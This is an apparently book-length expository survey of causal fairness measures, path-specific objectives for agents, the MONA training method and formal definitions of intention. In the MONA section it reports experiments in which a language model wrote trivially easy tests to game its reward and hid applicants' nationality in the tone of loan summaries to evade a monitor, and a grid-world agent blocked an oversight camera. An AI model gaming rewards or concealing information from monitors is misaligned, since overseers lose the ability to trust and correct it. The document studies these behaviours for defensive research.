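Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of the attribute as unfair, but a university might object that the quality of a school is a legitimate thing to consider. The standard example of a more selective view is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the university rejected female applicants more often than male ones. Women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) regard an effect of gender through the choice of department as fair, but a direct effect of gender on the decision as unfair.

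To separate these effects one needs a way to measure influence along some arrows and not others. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, started from a US court ruling on employment discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". For a male applicant, this means that the employer treats him as a woman while his qualifications stay as they are. With $x^*$ for male, $x$ for female, $Z$ for qualifications and $Y$ for hiring, the average of this effect is

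$$\mathbb{E}(Y_{x, Z_{x^*}}) - \mathbb{E}(Y_{x^*}).$$

Researchers could already isolate a direct effect by holding every intermediate variable fixed. They had no such method for indirect effects, because holding variables fixed never removes the direct arrow from cause to outcome. The nested counterfactual isolates indirect effects by using different values of the same variable along different arrows.

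This gives the general definition of a path-specific effect. Choose a set of arrows $\mathcal{P}$, a baseline value $a_0$ of the attribute and an alternative $a_1$. Set the attribute to $a_1$, but let the change travel only along arrows in $\mathcal{P}$. Every other arrow carries the value that its source would have had under $a_0$. Let $V_{\mathcal{P}}$ be the value that a variable $V$ then takes. The path-specific effect on $V$ is the difference between its average under this partial change and its average under the baseline:

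$$PSE_{\mathcal{P}}(V) = \mathbb{E}[V_{\mathcal{P}}] - \mathbb{E}[V_{a_0}].$$

An instrumental control incentive is defined the same way, with the agent's decision in place of the attribute. The effect along the path through the user's opinion is the 0.32 clicks that polarization added to each political post.

*Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) defines discrimination as an effect of a sensitive attribute along disallowed paths. Which paths are disallowed depends on the case. A fitness test may be a fair reason to turn down an applicant for a construction job but not for an accounting job, even though gender affects the test result in the same way in both cases.

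They also give an invented example of why correlations are not enough. In it, employers hire 5.95% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.15% of those without one, so convictions seem to make little difference. But nearly everyone with a conviction is a man, nearly everyone without one is a woman, and employers favor men, which hides a strong bias against people with convictions. If convictions were assigned at random, employers would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without one.

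To remove discrimination, Nabi and Shpitser consider the probability distributions in which the disallowed effect stays within chosen limits, and predict from the one closest to the real distribution. Their predictor has to average over every variable that the attribute affects along an unfair path, which discards what those variables reveal about the individual. Chiappa and Gillam correct the variables instead. If an unfair arrow lowers one group's test scores by three points, their method adds the three points back and keeps the rest of the score. Their standard, path-specific counterfactual fairness, requires the decision to match the one the person would have received if the attribute had been different along the unfair paths only. If every path counts as unfair, this becomes ordinary counterfactual fairness, as *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) points out.

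### Unfairness that training adds

Most of this work aims to keep unfairness in the data out of the predictions. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey, Chiappa and Everitt (2022) asked instead when training adds unfairness that the labels did not have. The collaboration between Chiappa and Everitt directly joined the two lines of research. The paper's graphs contain the attribute $A$, the features the predictor sees, the true label $Y$, the prediction $\hat{Y}$ as a decision node, and the training loss as a utility node that depends on $Y$ and $\hat{Y}$.

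Their measure compares two gaps. The average total variation of a variable, written $ATV$, is its expected value in one group minus its expected value in the other. Introduced total variation, $ITV$, is the amount by which the gap in predictions exceeds the gap in labels, whichever group each gap favors:

$$ITV = |ATV(\hat{Y})| - |ATV(Y)|.$$

Suppose a company predicts whether applicants will pass a hiring test from their degree, which is in either mathematics or statistics. Among the applicants, 80% of men and 20% of women studied mathematics. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. Therefore, 50.6% of men and 49.4% of women pass, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

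If the company trains with squared error, the best prediction is the probability of passing, which is 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians. The gap in predictions is also 0.012, so the introduced variation is zero. If it instead trains on the same data and features with zero-one loss, which penalizes every wrong yes-or-no answer equally, the best predictor predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It predicts a pass for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of 0.6, so the introduced variation is 0.588.

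Introduced variation is related to two established fairness standards. Separation requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute given the true label, and when labels are binary it rules out introduced variation. Sufficiency requires the label to be independent of the attribute given the prediction, and when predictions are binary it rules out a reduction in the gap. The converse fails for separation. The squared-error predictor in the hiring example violates it, because men who pass are still more likely than women who pass to have studied mathematics, yet the predictor adds nothing to the gap. A version of the measure that uses mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, gives an exact equation:

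$$I(\hat{Y}; A) - I(Y; A) = I(\hat{Y}; A \mid Y) - I(Y; A \mid \hat{Y}).$$

The left-hand side is the information that the predictor has added about the attribute. The first term on the right measures how much the predictor violates separation, and the second measures how much it violates sufficiency.

Ashurst and colleagues then identify the graphs on which training can reward introduced variation, in the sense that every optimal predictor has it. If the designer may use any loss function, this is possible exactly when some requisite feature is d-connected to the attribute. In the hiring example, the degree is such a feature. Almost all realistic graphs would meet this criterion, since nearly any useful feature has some statistical connection to gender or race.

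### When the predictor lacks the attribute

A stricter criterion applies to losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, for which the best prediction is the expected label given the inputs. Training can reward introduced variation only if the attribute also has value of information, meaning that it is not among the inputs and is d-connected to the loss given those inputs. In the hiring example, gender has no value of information because the degree blocks the only path from gender to the test result.

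Their second example is a music course in which it does. A system predicts whether students will pass the final test, using only whether they passed an earlier test. Half the men and half the women have high musical aptitude. Regardless of gender, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of the others pass the final test, so the labels are fair. But the earlier test is biased, because all the high-aptitude men pass it, compared with 90% of the high-aptitude women. Low-aptitude students pass it 5% of the time.

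A man who fails the first test certainly has low aptitude, whereas a woman who fails it has nearly a 10% chance of high aptitude. The predictor cannot tell them apart, so it gives both the same score, and more women fail. In the graph, the first test is a collider between gender and aptitude, and observing it opens the path between them. These are the best predictions under squared error, with and without gender as an input:

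| Students | Prediction without gender | Prediction with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Men who passed the first test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Women who passed the first test | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Men who failed the first test | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Women who failed the first test | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| All men | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| All women | 0.480 | 0.500 |

(Two entries in the published table differ from these, apparently by mistake, since they do not follow from the stated probabilities.)

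Without gender as an input, the predictor introduces a gap of 0.04 where the labels had none, and adding gender removes it. For any graph and any loss of this kind, including the attribute removes any gap the predictor would introduce. The best prediction is then the expected label given the attribute and everything else the predictor sees, and averaging that over a group gives the group's average label. This extends the conclusion from the red car example to nonlinear relationships.

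Adding gender lowers the score of women who passed the first test from 0.905 to 0.903 and raises the score of men who passed to 0.907. The loss is small, and women who failed gain much more, but a talented woman who passed could reasonably complain that the system marked her down for being a woman. By the 2017 definition she would be right, because the prediction about her would have been different if she had been a man. Adding gender removes the incentive for introduced variation but leaves the response incentive on gender, so a designer has to decide which of the two matters more.

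The remedy also stops working if the scores are turned into yes-or-no decisions. With a cutoff of 0.5, the system accepts everyone who passed the first test and rejects everyone who failed it, whether or not it knows their gender. It therefore accepts 52.5% of the men and 47.5% of the women. Accepting each student at random with the predicted probability would keep the averages equal, but most schools would probably not want to explain that method to applicants. The problem does not arise when the output is a quantity, such as an insurance payment.

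### Effects that move to another path

A total gap can hide what happens along each path. Ashurst and colleagues therefore define the path-specific introduced effect, which compares the effect of the attribute on predictions and on labels along corresponding paths:

$$PSIE_{\mathcal{P}} = |PSE_{\mathcal{P}}(\hat{Y})| - |PSE_{\mathcal{P}}(Y)|.$$

In one example, a system learns to imitate human reviewers who score résumés, but it sees only the applicant's degree. The reviewers give 5 points for a degree in either mathematics or statistics. They also unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians, and women make up 80% of the statisticians. The average score is therefore 5 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians, and these averages are the best predictions under squared error.

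Gender affects this system's scores only through the degree, so an auditor who considers degrees a reasonable criterion might approve it, even though the reviewers gave the degree itself no weight. Changing an applicant from male to female along only the path through the degree lowers the chance of a mathematics degree from 0.8 to 0.2. This changes the expected prediction by 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 points but not the expected human score, so the introduced effect is 0.72. Introduced total variation does not reveal this problem, because the gap is 2 points in human scores and only 0.72 in predictions. By that measure, the system has reduced unfairness by 1.28 points.

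This can happen even when the labels are fair. Suppose reviewers reward coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among men. A system that sees only the degree will still penalize statisticians for belonging to a field with many women.

This creates a difficulty for methods that suppress only the unfair paths. A predictor that saw both gender and degree would ignore the degree and give men 6 and women 4. If the designer forbids a direct effect of gender and trains again, the best remaining predictor gives 5.6 or 4.4 depending on the degree, and part of the forbidden effect has moved to the path the designer considers fair. A method like Chiappa and Gillam's can avoid this, at least when its causal model is accurate. It would first learn the effect of gender and then score everyone as though they were men, which gives every applicant a 6. Ashurst and colleagues think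 such methods may still carry some risk.

The graphical criterion for an introduced effect requires a directed path from the attribute to the prediction, within the chosen set, whose last node before the prediction is a requisite feature. This is the path-specific criterion that Everitt and colleagues left to future work in 2021. The 2022 paper leaves open whether squared error and similar losses allow a stricter criterion for path-specific effects.

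### Whether the effects appear in practice

Ashurst and colleagues generated random models with the PyCID software library to see how often introduced variation arises when a graph allows it. For each of the two criteria for introduced total variation, they sampled 1,000 six-node models that satisfied it and gave every node random probabilities. Introduced variation exceeded 0.01 in 20% of the models under zero-one loss and in 16% under losses like squared error. They describe this as a large proportion, but at least four in five of the flagged models had no introduced variation above that level. Random probabilities also may not resemble those in hiring or medicine, so the results provide little evidence of how common the problem is there.

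The amplification from yes-or-no predictions has since appeared in a separate line of research. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024), which does not cite the 2022 paper, describes a company that had hired 51% of male and 49% of female applicants. An optimal yes-or-no predictor that uses gender would have the company hire all the men and none of the women. The paper splits such a gap into the part inherited from real outcomes and the part added by rounding probabilities to yes or no, separately for each kind of causal path. Under its assumptions, an optimal probability score that uses the attribute and all the other relevant variables reproduces the real effect along every path, not just the overall gap.

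Their split raises the question of which disparities regulators should permit. US law lets employers use some criteria that disadvantage a group if the business needs them. Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish a weak form of this exception, which permits only the disparity in real outcomes, from a strong form, which also permits the disparity that rounding adds. If degrees fell under the weak form, the company with the hiring test could defend a gap of 0.012 but not the other 0.588. Plecko and Bareinboim also note that the US doctrine of disparate treatment, read causally, forbids direct effects of a protected attribute. Giving the predictor that attribute as an input creates such an effect, so the remedy from the music example could be illegal in hiring.

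In *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) build a similar concern into their definition of a fair predictor. Such a predictor must have no effect along forbidden paths and must reproduce the effect found in the data along allowed ones. In the résumé example, this would require the same score for both degrees. They give an exact condition for when such a predictor exists, and an algorithm that trades off the two requirements when it does not.

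The 2022 theorems describe optimal predictors, but actual training may amplify a gap for reasons that don't appear in any graph of the task. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show that gradient descent, the standard training method, can learn the majority's traits first and take much longer to learn features specific to a minority. A designer who stops training early then gets a stereotyped predictor, even if the optimal one would be fair.

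Introduced variation is easy to measure when the labels are available. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses nearly the same measure, the gap in predictions minus the gap in labels, to study automated scoring of English language learners. In lending or hiring, though, nobody observes how rejected applicants would have done. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines systems that fill in these missing labels with a second predictor, and finds that this predictor's errors distort the measured gap. Its conditions for bounding the true gap depend on the error among rejected people, which can't be measured without the missing labels.

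Labels can also be unfair themselves, and a predictor that copies them perfectly has no introduced variation. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighborhoods with more police have more arrests, so if the predictions reproduced that gap exactly, the city would send even more police to the same neighborhoods.

Path-specific measures also need the causal graph, and researchers rarely agree on one for social data. *Causal Humility* (2026) ran three standard algorithms for inferring graphs on the same census-based dataset of incomes. The resulting graphs differed substantially in which paths connected race, sex, age and marital status to salary. A missing arrow in such a graph may result from the algorithm or the choice of variables, so it is weak evidence that race has no effect. Uncertainty about the graph is a greater problem for fairness than for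 reward tampering, where the designer already knows many of the arrows. Some researchers now work with incomplete knowledge. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) trains predictors using graphs that are only partly known, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) computes a range for each effect where the data do not determine a single value.

Even with a known graph and good labels, a comparison of group averages can miss how a system treats individuals. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tested language models with and without written reasoning, in nine combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning widened the gap between groups in four combinations, narrowed it in four and left it about the same in one. But when the researchers compared predictions for matched pairs that differed in the sensitive attribute, reasoning created more bias than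 it removed in all nine combinations. Across all pairs, it introduced a difference in 3,508 cases and removed an existing difference in 620.

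## Training an agent to ignore some of its effects

Chiappa and Gillam's method removes a sensitive attribute's influence on a prediction along some paths and keeps it along others. The same calculation can be used to train an agent, with the agent's action replacing the attribute and its reward replacing the prediction. Training could then reward a recommender for clicks that come from choosing a suitable post, but not for clicks that come from changing the user's mind. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt developed this idea in 2022 in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

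Medical researchers already used path-specific effects to measure what a treatment does through some causal pathways and not others. In 2018, Nabi, Shpitser and a colleague optimized treatment policies for such an effect, in problems with a single time step. In a comment on the 2021 progress report by Everitt and colleagues, someone the developers called Ilya linked to two medical papers on policies that work "along some paths only". The developers replied that the second paper looked relevant to something they were working on in a different context. They didn't say what, but path-specific objectives fit the description.

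### Delicate state

The method is meant for what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call delicate state, meaning parts of the world that are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Their main example is a person's political beliefs. Rewarding a recommender for leaving its users with the right beliefs would require someone to write down which beliefs are right. Farquhar et al. instead propose giving the agent no reason to influence beliefs.

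A state can be hard to reward for several reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking of its possible values, or designers may be unable to put their ranking into words. A well-written reward may be unenforceable, because an agent that rewrites its reward function can also delete the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid the reward, as when a trading agent would profit from moving a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, just as judges may have to apply the law regardless of the political consequences. In all these cases, leaving the state out of the reward function isn't enough, because the state can still affect other things the agent gets rewarded for.

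Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots, but which someone could handle at random, or even use as a mallet, without opening. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face many influences. A designer can show that a state is unstable by finding one ordinary behavior that damages it, but nobody has a general way to prove stability.

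Training an agent to ignore its effects on part of the world differs from training it to keep that part unchanged. An agent trained to keep its users' beliefs unchanged would have an incentive to counteract a news story that was changing them. An agent that ignores its effects on beliefs has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to correct a falsehood.

### The path-specific objective

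The paper divides the state of the world at each time step into a delicate part, $Z$, and a robust part, $S$. The agent's action can affect both parts, each part can affect the other, and both can affect the reward. The designer picks a default action $\bar{a}$ and a policy $\pi$ that the agent is assumed to follow at later steps. The path-specific objective then scores an action $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}},$$

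which is the total reward the agent would get from $a$ if the delicate state developed as it would have under $\bar{a}$. Strictly, the objective is this quantity minus the total reward under the default action, but the subtracted term is the same for every $a$ and so doesn't change which action is best. This is the nested counterfactual from the definition of an instrumental control incentive, except that the agent now maximizes it.

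The incentive disappears because an agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective behaves exactly like an ordinary optimal agent in the altered model, where this score is the ordinary reward. In that model, the course of the delicate state is fixed in advance, so no arrow leads to it from the action or from the parts of the robust state that the action affects. By the graphical criterion, an agent can't have a control incentive on a variable that no path from its action reaches. The real environment still has all the arrows, so the agent's action can still affect the delicate state.

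In the invented recommender example, the user's opinion is the delicate state, and the apolitical post is a natural default. Under this default, every user stays neutral, so each post gets the same score as it did for the redesigned recommender, and the agent again shows apolitical posts.

However, the agent's behavior depends on the default. Suppose the designer chose the political post instead, perhaps because the site already showed mostly political posts. The calculation would then treat 80% of users as ending up polarized whatever the agent does. A political post would score 0.82, as it does for an ordinary agent. An apolitical post would score 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 from neutral users, plus 0.8 times the chance that a polarized user clicks on it, which is missing from the original table. Unless that chance is above 0.875, the agent will keep showing political posts and polarize 80% of its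 users, even though it has no control incentive on their opinions. The proof works for any default, so it doesn't show that the chosen default is a good one.

### Estimating the natural course of events

The designer also needs to know how the delicate state would develop under the default. The paper suggests three ways to estimate this:

- A policy baseline simulates what would happen if the agent followed some policy that the designer trusts. This is the most principled option, but it needs a good simulator of the whole system.
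- A state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to change by itself.
- A fixed state assumes that the delicate state keeps its present value, which is reasonable if it normally changes little.

Even a poor estimate removes the control incentive as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action, but it can still lead the agent to choose badly.

Designers must estimate path-specific effects that last for more than one time step, because experiments generally can't measure them. Suppose a post affects whether the user comes back tomorrow, and the designer treats the user's return as part of the robust state. The clicks that come from returning should count, but returning also exposes the user to more posts that may shift their opinion, and clicks gained through that shift should not count. To score a political post, the designer must combine the user's return after that post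 with the opinion the same user would have had after an apolitical one, which depends on whether they would have come back after the apolitical post. If half of users return after each post, an experiment can show those two rates but not whether the same people return in both cases, because each user can see only one of the posts first.

In 2005, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved more generally that experiments can't identify the effect if some variable downstream of the action influences the outcome along both a path that counts and one that doesn't. In a simulator, the designer can get around this problem by running the same simulated user twice. Without a simulator, the designer must add assumptions or accept an approximation.

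Several older proposals are path-specific objectives with different choices of delicate state and estimate. Current-reward-function optimization treats the reward function as the delicate state and holds it fixed. The counterfactual reward function uses a policy baseline. The redesigned recommender in *Agent Incentives*, which predicts clicks from users' original opinions, holds their preferences fixed. Decoupled approval gives the agent feedback on a different action from the one it took, so that tampering with the feedback doesn't favor the action that caused it. This amounts to a policy baseline in which the trusted policy is the agent's own, sampled a second time.

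These methods all work in the same way, so they all depend on stability. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that the methods' inventors had not acknowledged this. The assumption may be reasonable for a reward function on a well-isolated computer, but it is harder to defend for the users of a recommender system.

### Two experiments

The first experiment is a small decision problem in which an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes so much time that the reward is only 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can barge the person into a river, which the reward function does not penalize, and then take the short path. To measure what the designers want, the paper also calculates a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging.

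| Agent | Behavior | Reward | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short path if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agents use the fixed-state estimate, which scores each plan as though the person will stay where they are, so the short path seems worthless while the person is on it. If an agent accidentally knocks the person into the river, it takes the short path because the way is now clear. The paper counts this flexibility as an advantage, and an agent that always took the long path would get a lower corrected return. But a path-specific agent also has no reason to help the person out of the water.

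A penalty for barging would have solved this problem just as well. The method is for cases where nobody can write such a penalty, as in the second experiment. That experiment uses a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and users become more interested in the topics the system shows them. Gradient descent trains a population of recommenders, and every ten steps copies of the best ones replace the worst. This selection favors systems whose users have become predictable.

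The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. A critic of addictive apps might class loyalty as delicate too. They then used the path-specific objective to decide which recommenders to copy. Across 100 random seeds, all three estimates slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline was slightly more effective than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Krueger's remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users so that they benefit less from changes they cause, slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end.

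The path-specific objective didn't stop users' preferences from drifting. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed them somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed people the same topics more often. By the paper's definition, these preferences are unstable, so removing the incentive to influence them does not protect them.

An agent with no incentive to change a state can still harm it as a side effect. This is the method's main limit, and the redesigned recommender had it too. Armstrong and Gorman's objection also applies. To use the method, the designer needs a causal graph, some way to observe things like beliefs, and a defensible decision about which states are delicate.

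### Ignoring everything after the next step

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that avoids most of these requirements. It stops the agent from optimizing for anything that happens after its current step, so the designer doesn't have to single out a delicate state or predict how it would develop.

Its target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps to work. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such plans because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow. MONA credits an action $a$ in state $s$ only with

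$$r^{I}(s, a) + r^{A}(s, a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an approval score. The approval score is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. In a blog post about the work, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish foresight that comes from the reward from foresight that comes from optimization. A MONA agent can still learn long plans, but training only encourages the steps whose value the overseer can see.

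The paper uses causal influence diagrams to state its main safety claim. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, paths lead from the current action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent can have a control incentive on all of them. In MONA's diagram, an action's only utility nodes are the immediate reward and the approval. The agent can therefore have a control incentive on the immediate state and on these two nodes, but not on anything later. The short proof applies the path criterion from *Agent Incentives*.

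The diagrams were more useful for explaining MONA than for inventing it, since the idea of training agents on approval goes back to a 2014 proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. MONA is still a good use of them, because the designer directly controls the arrows that matter, which run from outcomes to the agent's objective. The proof also shows the remaining danger, because an incentive to control the approval is an incentive to mislead the overseer.

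### What MONA did in practice

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. The first two settings used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It got a reward for each valid and correct test, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the problem. One problem was to write a program that recognizes isosceles triangles. If every test used an isosceles triangle, the tests would all be correct, but a program that always answered "true" would pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests like these. It earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less during training but did better on the separate tests. The setting is somewhat artificial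 because the researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary model got a nearly perfect score and almost no penalties. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, so it must have been using nationality. It had learned to encode the information in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. The MONA model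 scored about 70%, the best possible result without nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. They suspect the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

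The third setting is a grid world with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes for a double reward. MONA's agent, which optimizes one step at a time, pushes in one box. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, there was a planning horizon at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera.

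### Where approval comes from

MONA's safety depends on the approval score being independent of outcomes. In the loan setting, the researchers also tried basing approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model would make from the summary. The hacking returned, and the trained model learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality in its decision. In the diagram, this kind of approval restores a path from the action through later events to the agent's reward.

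A prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The paper ranks ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the real outcome, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

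This independence can make the agent perform worse. MONA would find the best policy if the approval scores equaled the true long-term value of each action under that policy, but real overseers can't provide such scores. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA would have found the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top Go players but proved brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. For example, the programming model sometimes wrote a function that just listed the expected answer to each test.

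As in the earlier incentive analyses, removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave as intended. A plan that ends in a hack might look good to the overseer at every step. Or, as Farquhar, Lindner and Shah note, the agent might have a goal other than its reward and choose a single action that commits its future selves to that goal.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. Reward hacking has since become obvious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that often cheat on automated tests of their work and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. Some of this cheating, such as writing in the expected answers, takes a single step, so MONA would not prevent it.

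*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined whether a learned overseer could replace the ideal one in the grid world. In data released with the original work, a neural network trained in the ordinary way hacked the camera in 91.5% of episodes, while one trained with MONA and ideal approval never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath replaced the ideal approval with classifiers that estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended or hacking behavior. The best of these agents never hacked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments. An agent that fails at the task this often has little opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe.

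## When an agent intends an outcome

Knowing the incentives that a training setup creates is not enough to tell why a particular agent acted as it did. A recommender may polarize its users because polarized users click more, or as a by-product of showing them posts they would have clicked on anyway. We would say that it intends to polarize them only in the first case. The difference matters for blame and legal responsibility, and the usual definitions of lying and manipulation depend on intent.

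Computer scientists have tried to define intention since at least 1990 without agreeing on a definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that proposes its own numerical measure of intention, reports that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown called the attempt "the road to hell" in their textbook on multi-agent systems. The definition that uses causal influence diagrams grew out of work on moral puzzles.

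### Intention in the trolley problem

In the best-known of these puzzles, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Most people think it is reasonable to pull the lever, and that whoever does so intends to save the five but not to kill the one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, explained this judgment with structural causal models. They supposed that the outcome would happen whatever the agent did, then checked whether the agent still had a reason to act. The agent would have no reason to pull the lever if the five were going to survive anyway, but would still have good reason to pull it if the one man were going to die anyway.

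The definition of intention has two steps and uses the agent's own probabilities and utilities. An agent intends to affect a variable if the variable passes a test of this kind. It intends to bring about a particular value of that variable if that value gives it the highest expected utility among the values it thinks possible. The second step covers cases such as a surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer, knowing that the operation may be fatal. The surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death even if it happens.

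Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome depends on which variables the modeler chooses. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the side track. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting him and another for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable represents both, they intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the single variable when the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

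### The 2024 definition

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) moves this account into structural causal influence models, changes it in several ways, and gives three versions of the definition. In the first, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action when some other action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

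Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would be at least as happy to leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

This version fails when an agent has several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 6, so donating leaves her with 12 − 6 = 6. If she kept her money and one benefit came anyway, she would have only 4. She would therefore still donate, so no single benefit passes the test. But if two came anyway, she would have 8 and would rather not donate.

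The second version therefore lets the agent intend an outcome as part of a larger set. Guaranteeing the whole set must make another action just as good as the one the agent chose, and guaranteeing any smaller part of it must not. Each of Alice's benefits belongs to such a set, so she intends all three. The donation also signs her up for a newsletter that she doesn't care about. If guaranteeing a set that includes the newsletter makes another action just as good, so does guaranteeing the same set without it, so she doesn't intend to receive the newsletter.

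The third version deals with luck. A spy in an enemy navy sends signals to lure submarines into minefields, which may lie to the east or west. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it heads into the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted but did not intentionally cause it, because the submarine would have gone there whatever he sent. So the definition must specify the circumstances in which an agent intends an outcome. Ward and colleagues call a complete assignment of values to the exogenous variables a "setting", and they require the set of these settings to be as small as possible too.

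Formally, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat{\pi}$ a reference policy that it could have followed instead, and $U$ its total utility. Choose a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ and, for each of them, a set of settings. Let $\mathbf{W}$ stand for all these sets of settings together. The main condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi \mid \mathbf{W}}}\right].$$

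The left-hand side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. On the right-hand side, the agent follows the reference policy, but each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ takes the value it would have had under $\pi$ whenever the setting is one of those chosen for it. In all other settings, the variables follow their usual functions. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable in a setting if the variable is in $\mathbf{Y}$, the setting is among those chosen for it, and removing anything from $\mathbf{Y}$ or from any of the sets of settings would break the inequality.

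### A recommender and its alternatives

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a recommender that can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Half of its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the recommender observes each user's preference. Users watch anything addictive and anything that matches their preference. The recommender gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

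Suppose the recommender always shows addictive content, which earns 1. Always showing comedy would earn 0.5, because only comedy fans would watch. If drama fans were guaranteed to watch too, always showing comedy would earn 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the inequality would hold. Without the guarantee it fails, since 1 is more than 0.5. Extending the guarantee to comedy fans would be unnecessary because they watch comedy anyway. The recommender therefore intends the user to watch in the settings where the user prefers drama, and only in those.

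A different reference policy gives a different answer:

| Reference policy | What it earns | Settings in which the recommender intends the user to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Always show comedy | 0.5 | The user prefers drama |
| Always show drama | 0.5 | The user prefers comedy |
| Show each user what they don't like | 0 | All |
| Show each user what they like | 1 | None |

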